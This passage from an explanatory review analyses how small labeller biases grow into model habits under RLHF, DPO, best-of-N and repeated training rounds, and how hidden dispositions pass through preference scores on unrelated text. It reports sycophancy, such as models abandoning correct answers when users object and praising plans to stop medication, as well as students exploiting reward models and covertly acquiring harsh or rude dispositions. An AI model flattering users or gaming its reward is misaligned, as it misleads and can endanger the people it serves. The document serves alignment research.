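The factor p(1 − p) measures how much the starting model's answers vary in the trait. It is largest when half the answers have the trait and zero when all or none do, because training can only move probability between answers that the starting model already gives. For example, if the starting model almost never agrees with users who deny a particular fact, the reward has little effect on how often it agrees.

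When λ is small, exp(λr) is close to 1 + λr, and the change in the trait's share is approximately

λ · p(1 − p) · (mean reward with the trait − mean reward without it)

Under weak optimisation, the direction of the change depends only on the gap in mean reward. A developer can measure this gap before training by sampling answers, sorting them by the trait and comparing their average scores.

Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the averages. Suppose every answer with the trait scores 1. Of the answers without it, 95% score 0 and 5% are excellent and score 5. The averages are 1 and 0.25, so weak optimisation (λ = 0.2) favours the trait, raising its share of answers from 20% to 22%. Under stronger optimisation (λ = 1), the excellent answers outweigh the others and the trait's share falls to 7.5%. Shapira and colleagues use a similar construction to show that the direction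 of the effect can reverse as λ grows. A small gap in average scores is therefore a reliable guide to the direction only under weak optimisation.

### From labels to a gap in reward

Optimisation enlarges a gap in reward between answers with the trait and answers without it, but doesn't create the gap. Shapira and colleagues trace the gap to the labels, assuming a reward model with unlimited data and capacity. The gap depends only on mixed pairs, in which exactly one answer has the trait, because other pairs can't distinguish answers with the trait from answers without it. If the labeller's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the gap in mean reward equals the average of the log-odds ln[P/(1 − P)] over the mixed pairs, where P is the labeller's probability of preferring the answer with the trait.

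A labeller can favour answers with a trait in most comparisons even when their average log-odds of winning is negative. Suppose 95% of the answers with the trait beat an answer without it 60% of the time, while the other 5% contain a glaring error and win one comparison in 10,000. The labeller then picks the answer with the trait in 57% of mixed pairs, but the average log-odds is −0.08, because a few near-certain losses outweigh many narrow wins. A developer who looked only at this average would expect training to make the trait rarer, but that happens only when λ is below about 0.04. At λ = 1 the trait's share has grown from 20% to 26%, because training has almost eliminated the answers with the error and the remaining answers with the trait score higher than those without it.

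Real labellers also contradict themselves. If a labeller prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce its choices. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap is still positive if the average log-odds exceeds ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error on the probabilities for mixed pairs, and all those probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1, a labeller that prefers the trait 60% of the time meets the condition if the average error is three percentage points, but not if it is four. If the condition fails, the gap may still be positive, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

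A rater may favour a sycophantic answer because agreement seems supportive, or because the rater shares the user's mistake and thinks the answer is correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels are more biased when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Using a separate labeller would avoid this, but a language model that shares the user's misconception would still prefer the wrong answer, even if told not to flatter.

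### What a preference of 60 to 40 becomes

Suppose people don't care whether an answer ends with an offer of further help, but the labeller, choosing between two equally good answers, picks the one with the offer 60% of the time. The offer then adds ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41, to the reward. If answers with and without the offer have the same distribution of quality, training multiplies the odds of the offer by 1.5 to the power λ.

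Suppose the starting model adds the offer to 20% of its answers (odds of 0.25). At λ = 1 the odds rise to 0.375, so 27% of answers include the offer. The share is 65% at λ = 5 and 94% at λ = 10. The table also shows what happens when 10% of the labels are reversed at random, and when the offer starts out rare.

| Optimisation strength λ | Starting at 20% | Starting at 20%, with 10% of labels reversed | Starting at 1% |
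|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 26% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 65% | 56% | 7% |
| 10 | 94% | 86% | 37% |

A rare trait spreads very slowly at first because the factor p(1 − p) is small. The factor grows as the trait becomes more common, so rarity delays the spread but does not prevent it.

A λ of 10 corresponds to a KL penalty weight, β, of 0.1. Some training runs use a lower weight. *DeepSeekMath* uses 0.04, which would correspond to λ = 25, although the two numbers are not strictly comparable because GRPO rescales the rewards. Training also often stops before it reaches the exact solution. The table is therefore best read as showing the direction in which training pushes a model and how far it could go, not as a forecast for a particular model.

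Stronger optimisation can make up for a smaller reward gap. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that multiplying the reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. A labeller that prefers the offer 55% of the time produces half the gap, about 0.20, and leads to nearly the same shares when λ is doubled. Without any KL penalty, the optimum puts all probability on the highest-scoring answer, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls preference collapse. If training then runs long enough, a 51% preference leads to the same result as a 99% preference.

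The answer with the offer wins 60% of single votes, but it wins 87% of the time when the label is the majority of 32 independent votes, with ties broken at random. This increases the gap in log-odds from 0.41 to 1.9, and λ = 1 is then enough to raise the share of answers with the offer from 20% to 63%.

The same arithmetic means that strong optimisation exaggerates accurate preferences too. If 60% of people really liked the offer, a student trained at λ = 10 would still include it 94% of the time. The fact that a student overdoes something therefore does not prove that its labeller was biased.

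### Why random errors behave differently

Random labelling errors can weaken a bias but cannot create one. Reversing 10% of the labels at random turns a preference of 60% into one of 58%, because 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and the gap shrinks from 0.41 to 0.32. If the labeller had no preference, the labels still split 50 to 50 after the reversal, so the gap stays at zero and the offer remains at 20% for every λ.

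They are not a remedy either, because they weaken the reward for quality by about the same proportion. If a developer raises λ to compensate, the growth of the trait returns along with the quality.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly reversed up to half the labels in a human preference dataset and trained reward models on the result. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank steadily, as the theory predicts. It halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed for a model with 86 million parameters, and about 33% for one with 2 billion. But with half the labels reversed, which leaves pure noise, the scores still correlated with answer length at 0.39, compared with 0.16 for clean labels.

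A model cannot learn to prefer long answers from labels that are pure noise, so the preference presumably came from the reward model's earlier training or from the way it learns. The theory leaves this out because it assumes that the reward model learns everything from an unlimited supply of labels. In practice, noisy labels may increase the influence of leanings the reward model already has, such as the values that Christian and colleagues traced to the base model.

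Wu also found that reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. A labeller probably makes more of its mistakes on close pairs, so assuming that errors are spread evenly may be too optimistic.

### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-N selection keeps the highest-scoring of N answers from the starting model, either to show to the user or, as in rejection sampling, for fine-tuning. Shapira and colleagues show that selection changes a trait's share by

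N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the proportion of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. As N grows, the power N − 1 gives more and more weight to the very top of the ranking. The role of λ passes to N, and a trait again becomes more frequent if it is overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers.

Unlike training with a KL penalty, best-of-N uses only the ranking of the answers, so the size of a bonus doesn't matter when the answers are otherwise equal. In that case, any bonus for offering further help makes the method pick an answer with the offer whenever there is one among the N. If 20% of answers contain the offer to begin with, the share rises to 59% for N = 4 and 97% for N = 16. When the answers also differ in quality, a small bonus decides fewer of the choices and the trait grows more slowly. A reward model like Wu's, whose scores are nearly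 meaningless but lean slightly towards length, could therefore do more harm through best-of-N than through training with a KL penalty, where a weak score has a weak effect.

### What experiments and a deployed model show

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on three public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. They took factual questions, many from the benchmarks TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, and either added a wrong guess by the user or had the user challenge a correct answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. On about 30% to 40% of the prompts, the answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average. The largest reward model did no better than the smallest.

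A different model then answered the same prompts without such instructions, and the reward model selected the highest-scoring of N answers to each prompt (best-of-N). As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the gap had favoured agreement, and less often where it had favoured correction. The gap thus predicted the direction of the change for a model that had not been used to measure it. But the same reward model both measured the gap and selected the answers, so the experiment supports the step from reward to behaviour, not the earlier step from labels to reward. In a separate comparison, a model trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, was more sycophantic than its starting model, which fits the theory but is evidence from a single pair of models.

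A preference for a confident tone may also explain part of the gap behind the 30% to 40% figure. Answers written under different instructions differ in tone as well as in agreement, the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment, and reward models tend to give lower scores to expressions of doubt. On most prompts, the gap favoured correction. A count of prompts doesn't show whether a student becomes more sycophantic overall, because that depends on how large the gaps are and how often the starting model agrees with the user on each prompt.

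All three reward models learned from human labels. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback from explicit rules or models, which might avoid the biases of human raters. This is doubtful for prompted labellers, because the judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the flattering answer far more often than people did. A larger bias in the labels also makes the bias grow faster in the student.

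A minor preference in a training reward can become a noticeable habit in a released model. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage the "Nerdy" personality, which users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin".

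During training, such words became more common at nearly the same relative rate in answers produced without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward didn't apply to those answers. The formulas treat every prompt separately, so they would predict no change in them. A real student model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a habit rewarded on some prompts can spread to the rest. Later training also reused the model's own answers, which probably reinforced the habit. The case is good evidence that a small tilt in reward can spread a rare trait, but not that an LLM labeller caused it, because OpenAI doesn't say whether a language model supplied the reward.

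### How a labeller can reward a trait it doesn't care about

A preference label records which answer won, but not why. If better answers also tend to have a certain trait, that trait will appear more often in the winning answers, even if the labeller judged only quality.

Suppose half of the starting model's answers are good and half are poor. The labeller prefers a good answer to a poor one 80% of the time and is indifferent to everything else. The offer of further help appears in 30% of the good answers and 10% of the poor ones, so in 20% overall. When only one answer in a pair contains the offer, that answer wins 59% of the time. This is almost the same rate as for the labeller with a 60% preference for the offer.

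What the student learns now depends on how well the reward model detects quality. A perfect reward model would attribute the wins to quality and give the offer no bonus. The offer would still become more frequent as good answers replaced poor ones, but it would appear in at most 30% of answers, its rate among good answers. A reward model that could detect only the offer, and not quality, would give the offer a bonus of 0.38, and at λ = 10 the offer would appear in 92% of answers. Real reward models fall between these extremes, and the harder quality is to judge, the more likely they are to rely on a feature that is easy to detect.

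*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) reports that preference data in which a trait occurred alongside higher quality raised the trait's frequency from 10.0% to 21.4% in one ordinary model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in another.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, derive how much weight DPO gives to a feature that has no bearing on quality. They assume that the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of its features and that score differences are small. Under these assumptions, the weight has two sources. One is a mean bias, where winning answers have more of the feature on average than losing ones. The other, which they call leakage, is a correlation between the feature and quality, which can lead DPO to give the feature some of the weight that belongs to quality.

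The formula subtracts the leakage term from the mean bias, so the two can cancel. They cancel exactly if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model on quality alone and the student can measure quality perfectly, as with the perfect reward model above. Otherwise some weight usually remains. Collecting more pairs doesn't remove it because, as *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) explains, both terms depend only on the distribution from which the pairs come.

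Moya and colleagues illustrated the consequences with an experiment on invented hotels, in which price, distance and rating determined which of two hotels was better. The age of the building, the size of the lobby and the number of employees did not, but they correlated with quality in the training data. After DPO, a language model picked the better hotel in 92% of new pairs in which the correlation still held. Accuracy fell to 74% when the researchers suppressed the correlation and to 64% when they reversed it. The setting is artificial, but it let the researchers specify which features should count, which nobody knows for certain in real preference data.

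The confounding is especially strong when all winning answers come from one model and all losing answers from another. Delta learning pairs a strong model's answers with a weak model's and assumes that the strong model's answer is better. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) shows that any habit in which the two models differ then helps to predict the label. If the strong model uses lists in 90% of its answers and the weak one in 10%, a rule that ignores quality, picks the answer with a list, and guesses when both or neither has one predicts the label correctly 90% of the time.

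In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) observed the effect in OLMo 3, an openly documented language model. When the user objected to a correct answer, the model gave it up 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after. About half of the preference pairs came from delta learning, with Qwen3-32B as the strong model and Qwen3-0.6B as the weak one, and the strong model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the weak one. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and training with the labels reversed produced a rate of 0.6%.

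For most of the other half, GPT-4.1 had judged answers from a pool of 23 models. Training on these pairs alone also raised sycophancy, but by less than half as much as training on the full dataset. Blank and colleagues suggest that more capable models write better answers and are also more sycophantic, so a judge that selects for quality also favours the more sycophantic models. They did not test this explanation separately, and GPT-4.1 may have had biases of its own. But their explanation would account for the smaller effect, because quality and sycophancy are less closely linked across 23 models than across two.

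### When the trait does not grow

In Tülu 3, another openly documented model, sycophancy fell slightly during DPO even though all the preference pairs came from a pipeline with a GPT judge. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers with delta-learning pairs for the same prompts, sycophancy more than doubled. So a model judge doesn't always make a student more sycophantic, and the choice of models that write the answers can matter more than the choice of judge.

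According to the theory, a trait's frequency does not change if the starting model always or never shows the trait, or if answers with and without it have the same average of exp(λr). The trait becomes less frequent if that average is lower for answers that show it. Developers can also deliberately stop a trait from becoming more frequent by penalising it in the reward, and Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that does this.

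A labeller's bias can keep a trait more common than it would otherwise be, even when training makes the trait rarer. Suppose the labeller gives answers that offer further help its usual bonus of 0.41, but those answers are otherwise worse by 0.5 points of reward. The total gap is −0.09, and at λ = 10 the offer falls from 20% of answers to 9%. Without the bias it would have fallen to 0.2%. A developer who compared the student only with its starting model would see an improvement and have no reason to suspect the labeller.

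## Traits that pass through labels on unrelated text

A student can acquire a labeller's preference even from labels on text unrelated to that preference. In every example so far, some of the labelled answers contained the trait that spread, such as offering further help, agreeing with the user or mentioning goblins, so a developer could have found the trait by reading them.

Researchers first observed this with written data rather than labels. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data that never mentions it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) summarise the set-up in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A teacher model receives an instruction such as "You love cats" and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything else and fine-tune a student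 model on the remaining lists. The student starts as a copy of the same model and never sees the instruction, but after training it often names cats as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B.

The likely reason is that the instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A model uses the same parameters for numbers and for animals, so training the student to write the teacher's numbers can also change what it says about animals. Researchers still disagree about the details, but the signal can be very simple. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's lists with artificial ones. They drew each number at random, weighted by how often the teacher had started a list with it. The artificial lists preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models with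 160 million parameters, and 5% to 36% in OLMo models with about a billion.

The effect depends heavily on how the student is trained and tested. Nief and colleagues trained a student with Qwen's default system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of each conversation. The student named wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 13% without it, compared with 9% before training. The researchers concluded that subliminal learning was an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters.

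*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that this conclusion was too strong. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest possible add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But with 500,000 lists, the preference also passed strongly to the fully fine-tuned student.

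Feng and colleagues also found an exception to the rule that a larger β weakens the trait a student picks up. They used DPO to train students on pairs from an existing preference dataset, selected to fit a hidden love of owls. The students barely acquired the preference at a β of 0.02, and raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened it. Their explanation is that a tighter KL constraint favours simple changes that account for many examples at once, and a liking for one animal may be such a change. Developers therefore can't rely on a strong KL penalty to keep hidden preferences out.

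### Preferences carried by scores alone

A labeller can pass much less information to a student than a teacher can, because the student never imitates anything the labeller writes. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) still reports a similar effect when a biased model supplied only the preference labels. The most detailed evidence is in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), which used GRPO, a method in which the student learns from scores on its own answers.

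The students were Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. Each wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.47. The labeller was a copy of the same model with a preference for one animal, and it scored each list by the log probability it assigned to that list. The rules excluded the animals' names, and a list that broke the rules received the lowest score in its group.

Kim and Choi combined two students, two ways of giving the labeller its preference (a system prompt or fine-tuning), two kinds of list and six pairs of animals, which made 48 combinations that they call cells. They excluded two cells before applying any labeller because the untrained student produced too few valid lists.

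A student's preferences also drift for reasons unrelated to the labeller's favourite animal. Kim and Choi therefore ran the training in pairs. Both students in a pair started from the same weights and saw the same prompts, but one labeller preferred, say, sloths and the other lemurs. The outcome of a pair is

S = ½ · (change in B with the sloth labeller − change in B with the lemur labeller)

where B is the average of log[P(sloth)/P(lemur)] over 40 test sentences. In the first eight pairs of one cell, B fell by 0.59 on average with the sloth labeller and by 0.77 with the lemur labeller. Both students moved towards lemurs, but the one with the sloth labeller moved less, so S is +0.09. Without the second run, the sloth labeller would have appeared to make its student like sloths less.

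After 80 training steps, 17 of the 46 remaining cells showed a shift at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning about one in twenty such findings should be a false alarm. An eighteenth cell just missed this threshold but met the study's looser one. All 18 shifts were toward the labeller's preference, and six occurred with lists of numbers. Kim and Choi did not establish an effect in the other 28 cells, but there could be a small one.

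The shifts were small, averaging S = 0.035 across the 18 cells. At that value, the ratio of the two animals' probabilities differs between the paired students by a factor of about 1.07. If one student gave both names the same probability, the other would favour one of them by about 52 to 48. Actual answers changed even less. Kim and Choi sampled answers in twelve cells and found a shift towards the labeller's animal in two. Both shifts were below one percentage point, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

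Another experiment supports the claim that the scores caused the shift. In two cells, Kim and Choi gave both students the average of the two labellers' scores, which removed only the differences between them. S fell from 0.073 to −0.034 in one cell and from 0.089 to 0.004 in the other, and neither new value differed significantly from zero. The students still changed about as much overall as before.

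### Four stages at which the effect can fail

The formulas for optimisation would predict no effect here, because a list of numbers doesn't express a preference for sloths. Kim and Choi instead trace the preference through four stages they call emission, absorption, transfer and behaviour.

Emission means that the preference leaves a trace in the scores. In 45 of the 46 cells, labellers that preferred different animals disagreed about the lists more than labellers that preferred the same animal. When the lists contained invented words, labellers tended to favour strings that shared letters with their animal's name. When the lists contained numbers, each animal went with a preference for larger or smaller ones, unrelated to the animal's real size. Much of this preference remained when the prompt said "You hate" instead of "You love", so merely mentioning the animal seems to produce most of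 it. When both labellers' prompts named both animals and differed only in which one they favoured, emission fell to a fifth or less, so a labeller can have a preference that hardly appears in its scores.

Absorption means that the lists the labeller favours are ones that move the student towards the same preference. For a single small training step, the change in the student's preference is approximately

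η · Σ Aᵢkᵢ

where η is the learning rate, Aᵢ is the advantage of list i (its score relative to the rest of its group), and kᵢ measures how much the student's preference for the animal rises when list i becomes more probable. Suppose a group contains two lists with advantages of +1 and −1. If their k values are 0.03 and 0.01, the preference rises by 0.02η. If both are 0.02, the two effects cancel. With the values the other way round, the preference falls, although the labeller's scores are the same. The labeller's preference alone therefore doesn't determine whether the student moves towards it or away from it.

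Transfer accumulates through these steps over the whole training run. As the student learns, its lists change, and so does the relation between the scores and the preference. In some runs this relation started near zero and grew, and in others it reversed. Results varied so much between random seeds that a single pair of runs gives almost no information about a cell.

Behaviour depends on whether the shift reaches the words the student would answer with. In one cell, the shift favoured the capitalised singular "Warbler", the word that would begin a direct answer, and the student's choices moved slightly. The shift in a sloth and lemur cell was about twice as large, but it did not favour "Sloth", and the choices stayed the same.

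### When another model supplies the scores

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with labellers built on the other student's model, and in eight conditions with 8-billion-parameter labellers from both model families. These labellers' preferences still affected the scores, but on different lists. Their disagreements about the lists had a correlation of at most 0.12 with those of labellers copied from the student.

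No cell showed a reliable shift with a labeller from the other family. The average S over all 46 cells was 0.002, with an uncertainty range that included zero, compared with 0.016 for copies of the student. None of the 16 combinations with larger labellers produced a reliable shift either, even when the labeller came from the student's own family. Absorption thus seems to require a closer match between the two models than a shared developer and a similar design.

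In experiments with number lists written by a teacher, the effect is also weaker between different models, but results differ on whether it disappears. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student. Tang and colleagues found some transfer in every combination they tried. When a Pythia student learned from a copy of itself, 97% of runs ended with a stronger preference than any control run, and the median gain in those runs was 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, only 14% of runs did so, with a median gain of 2.5 points. A study with few runs could easily miss an effect that appears in one run out of seven.

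Using different models as teacher and student may offer less protection in on-policy distillation, where the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. These probabilities carry far more information than a single score, and they cover animal names even where the text contains none. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. When they removed animal names from the training objective in a related experiment, almost nothing passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

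### Rude, harsh and persuasive labellers

A liking for sloths is harmless, so Kim and Choi also tested traits a developer would not want. One labeller's prompt expressed a liking for being rude, harsh or persuasive, and the paired labeller's for being polite, gentle or neutral. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. The experiment had twelve cells, each with 40 pairs of runs.

By the end of training, six cells showed a reliable shift, but in two of them the student had moved away from the labeller's disposition. With numbers, for example, the Qwen student whose labeller favoured rudeness described itself as more polite than its twin. A developer who noticed the student's new disposition could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the labeller.

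The clearest case was harshness in the Qwen student that wrote invented words. The shift was consistent, averaging 0.95 standard deviations across the pairs of runs, but it was small. The choices implied by the student's probabilities changed by less than one percentage point. The test questions were also about the student's own manner, such as "What is your style when you reply?", and a model that is slightly more likely to call itself harsh won't necessarily treat users more harshly. Kim and Choi regard the result as a safety risk. It does show that an undesirable disposition can pass to a student this way, but it is weak evidence that the student would be noticeably worse to use.

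### Why filtering the text does not help, and what might

A content filter can only remove text that shows the trait. None of the 2.6 million number lists that Kim and Choi recorded during training contained an animal's name. Deleting unusual lists would not solve the problem either, because the information is in which ordinary lists the labeller scores higher. Two labellers with opposite preferences can score the same set of lists, so a person who reads only the lists can't tell which labeller scored them.

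Filters can still catch more obvious leaks. In one cell, 13% to 18% of the Qwen student's early lists contained words such as "squishy" and "slithery", which suggest a slug without naming it. The labeller that preferred slugs favoured these lists. They accounted for about a quarter of the initial alignment between the scores and the student's preference, so removing them would have left most of the effect. The other 17 positive results did not depend on this cell.

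The trait is also hard to detect by inspecting the labeller's scores. Labellers with different favourite animals gave nearly the same scores, and what they had in common made up at least 96% of their effect. Making the scores coarser, by keeping only the order of the eight lists in each group, left the shift about the same in the two cells where Kim and Choi tried it.

The researchers propose a check before training. The developer gives one copy of the labeller a disposition and another copy the opposite disposition, has both score a sample of the student's answers, and measures emission and absorption. In the experiment with undesirable dispositions, the three cells with the least absorption showed no shift at any point, and the other nine began to shift in the predicted direction.

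The check is less useful for predicting where training will end. By the last step, the correlation between absorption and the shift in these twelve cells was only 0.14. In the animal experiment, a rule based on absorption was correct for 57% of cells when predicting whether they would show an established effect, but always predicting no effect would have been correct for 61%. The check also covers only dispositions that someone has thought to test, and it measures whether a disposition could pass between the two models, not whether the labeller has it. Using a labeller that is not a copy of the student is simpler and better supported by evidence, although that labeller can still favour visible traits such as length or flattery.

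### From small models to production training

Subliminal learning from text occurs in models much larger than Kim and Choi's students, so the small size of those students is not enough reason to dismiss the effect. It can also pass on more than a liking for an animal. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student with 35 billion parameters learned from a copy of itself that had been fine-tuned to count letters. The student saw only the copy's answers to other instructions, but its letter-counting accuracy rose by up to 32.5 percentage points, to 59.8%. However, those larger students imitated whole answers, and nobody has yet shown an effect of this size from scores alone.

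Kim and Choi's scores were also unusual, because a production labeller normally gives a verdict or a rubric score instead of the exact probability of a text. With verdicts or rubric scores, many answers tie, which leaves less room for a hidden preference to affect their order. Longer training did not enlarge the effect in the one cell where Kim and Choi doubled the number of steps, though it might elsewhere. In that cell, S peaked at 0.10 near step 48 and had fallen to 0.02 by step 160.

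The planted preferences show what can pass between two models, but not how often this happens by accident. If the labeller is an unmodified copy of the student, the student already has any values the labeller inherited from its base model, so little is left to transmit. If the labeller is a different model, its scores probably have little hidden effect. The main concern is therefore a copy of the student that has acquired a new trait, for example through further fine-tuning or a prompt that describes a character. This case is realistic, since DeepSeek used V3's judgements to train V3 itself.

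Production training mostly uses meaningful text, where a labeller can pass on a preference more directly. A labeller that favours harshness can give harsh answers higher scores, and the student will learn from those answers. Transfer through text unrelated to the trait matters more if the developer has deleted the harsh answers, because the labeller's ranking of the remaining ones may still reflect some of its preference.

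## What happens over repeated rounds of labelling and training

Developers usually keep updating a released model with new preference labels, and later they build its successor partly from text that the model wrote or judged. A labelling bias that does little harm in one round can therefore affect the next round too. Whether it grows depends on what carries over between rounds. In the simplest case, the labeller stays the same. In self-rewarding training, the student labels its own answers, so the labeller changes whenever the student does. The rounds can also be successive models, each starting afresh and learning from its predecessor's data.

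### The arithmetic of several rounds

Suppose again that the labeller picks the answer with an offer of further help 60% of the time when two answers are equally good. At λ = 1, one round of training multiplies the odds of the offer by 1.5, which raises its share from 20% to 27%. If each later round starts from the previous round's student and measures the KL penalty relative to that student, the odds grow by another factor of 1.5 each time, and three more rounds raise the share to 36%, 46% and 56%. Four rounds at λ = 1 have the same effect as one round at λ = 4, so the bias can still build up over many rounds even if the training in each round is gentle.

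If each round restarts from the original model, the share stays near 27%, because the same labeller and the same starting point give the same result. The share also stays near 27% if training continues from the last student but the KL penalty is still measured against the original model, provided training reaches the exact solution.

In all these cases the labeller's preference remains 60 to 40. The bias itself can grow only if the labels depend on the student. Suppose that from the second round on, the newest model's answer always beats the original model's. When only one answer in a pair contains the offer, it probably came from the newest model, which writes offers more often. The log-odds that the answer with the offer wins then equal the difference between the two models' log-odds of writing one. At λ = 1, training adds this difference to the newest model's log-odds, so the difference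 doubles every round. With restarts, training only reproduces the difference.

| Labels and starting point (λ = 1, original share 20%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 60/40 labeller, continuing from the last student | 27% | 36% | 46% | 56% |
| Fixed 60/40 labeller, restarting from the original | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Newest model always wins after round 1, continuing | 27% | 36% | 56% | 86% |
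| Newest model always wins after round 1, restarting | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% |

The restarted model in the last row stays at 27% only because λ is exactly 1. Under stronger optimisation its share would grow even with restarts, and under weaker optimisation it would fall back towards 20%.

### New labels from the same labeller

Repeated labelling can also help keep the reward model accurate as the student changes, because the new labels cover the latest student's answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a fixed reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of a human labeller. In each round, it labelled new pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, a much smaller reward model learned from those labels, and a student with 410 million parameters trained using the smaller model's scores as its reward.

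In the first round, the large labeller gave negative final scores to students that had moved far from their starting model. In later rounds, the small reward model agreed more closely with the labeller, and this collapse disappeared as long as each round's student restarted from the starting model. Restarting and pooling the labels from all rounds gave the best results. Students that continued from the previous round's student did not recover once they had exploited the reward model, and their average score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

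These gains are only in how accurately the small reward model copies its labeller. Wolf and colleagues treated the labeller's scores as the truth, so any bias in them would have counted as correct, and a model that copied the scores better would have reproduced that bias more faithfully.

Leaving the reward model unchanged is no safer, because the student can learn to exploit it, as happened in *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025). Retraining the reward model on data from the loop substantially reduced this exploitation, and adding a little real data improved the student further.

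### When each model trains on its own outputs

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether training models on their own outputs is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. They gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism ("lucky") or a mystical, effusive tone ("bliss"). Each model then supplied the training data for the next. GPT-4o-mini rated from 1 to 100 how strongly the answers showed the trait. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points higher than in the first trained model.

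When each round started afresh and the new model imitated its predecessor's text, most traits persisted or faded. With free-form documents, traits grew in 12 of 270 trials. With chat answers, growth depended on small details of the run. For example, the lucky trait grew after 24 initial examples but dropped almost to zero after 26. Roe and colleagues also repeated selected experiments with new random seeds. The trait grew in 43 of the 170 repeats that kept the same first model, mostly for hopelessness, but in only one of the 170 that retrained the first model as well.

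DPO gave a different result. In each round, the winning answers came from the latest model and the losing ones from the original. When training continued from the latest model, the lucky and bliss traits grew reliably over a wide range of settings, while misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment hardly at all. When every round restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and in that case the trait stopped growing after the second round.

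This is roughly the pattern in the lower half of the table, although the numbers don't match. The study used β between 0.025 and 0.4 (λ between 2.5 and 40), and with those values traits would grow even with restarts if training reached the exact solution. But the main experiments used at most 160 pairs per round and trained on each pair once, so training probably stopped far short of that solution.

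When Roe and colleagues kept training one model on its own documents without any preference pairs, they found no significant amplification. A trait seems to grow only when each round continues from the last model and the labels favour whatever distinguishes the newest model from an older one.

These DPO experiments used no judge and marked the newest model's answer as the winner of every pair, as if a labeller had an absolute preference for it. Real labellers have a much weaker preference for their own answers, and one that judged on quality might start to penalise a trait once it became extreme. The experiments therefore show how such labels would affect a student, but not how often a real labeller would produce them.

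When a trait grew, the model's output usually got worse in other ways. One model trained by imitation, in which the trait grew by chance, ended up writing almost nothing but emojis. After DPO, sentences became very short, but the coherence ratings often stayed high, so a developer who relied on them could miss the change. Some models that grew more sycophantic also remained fluent. In response to plans to stop medication or replace surgery with essential oils, they gave stock phrases of praise and never advised against the plans.

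### Models that label their own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model to both write answers and judge them. They first fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 3,200 sample answers and 1,630 sample evaluations that agreed with human rankings. For each new prompt, the model wrote four answers and scored them out of five. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair for DPO, and the resulting model repeated the procedure once.

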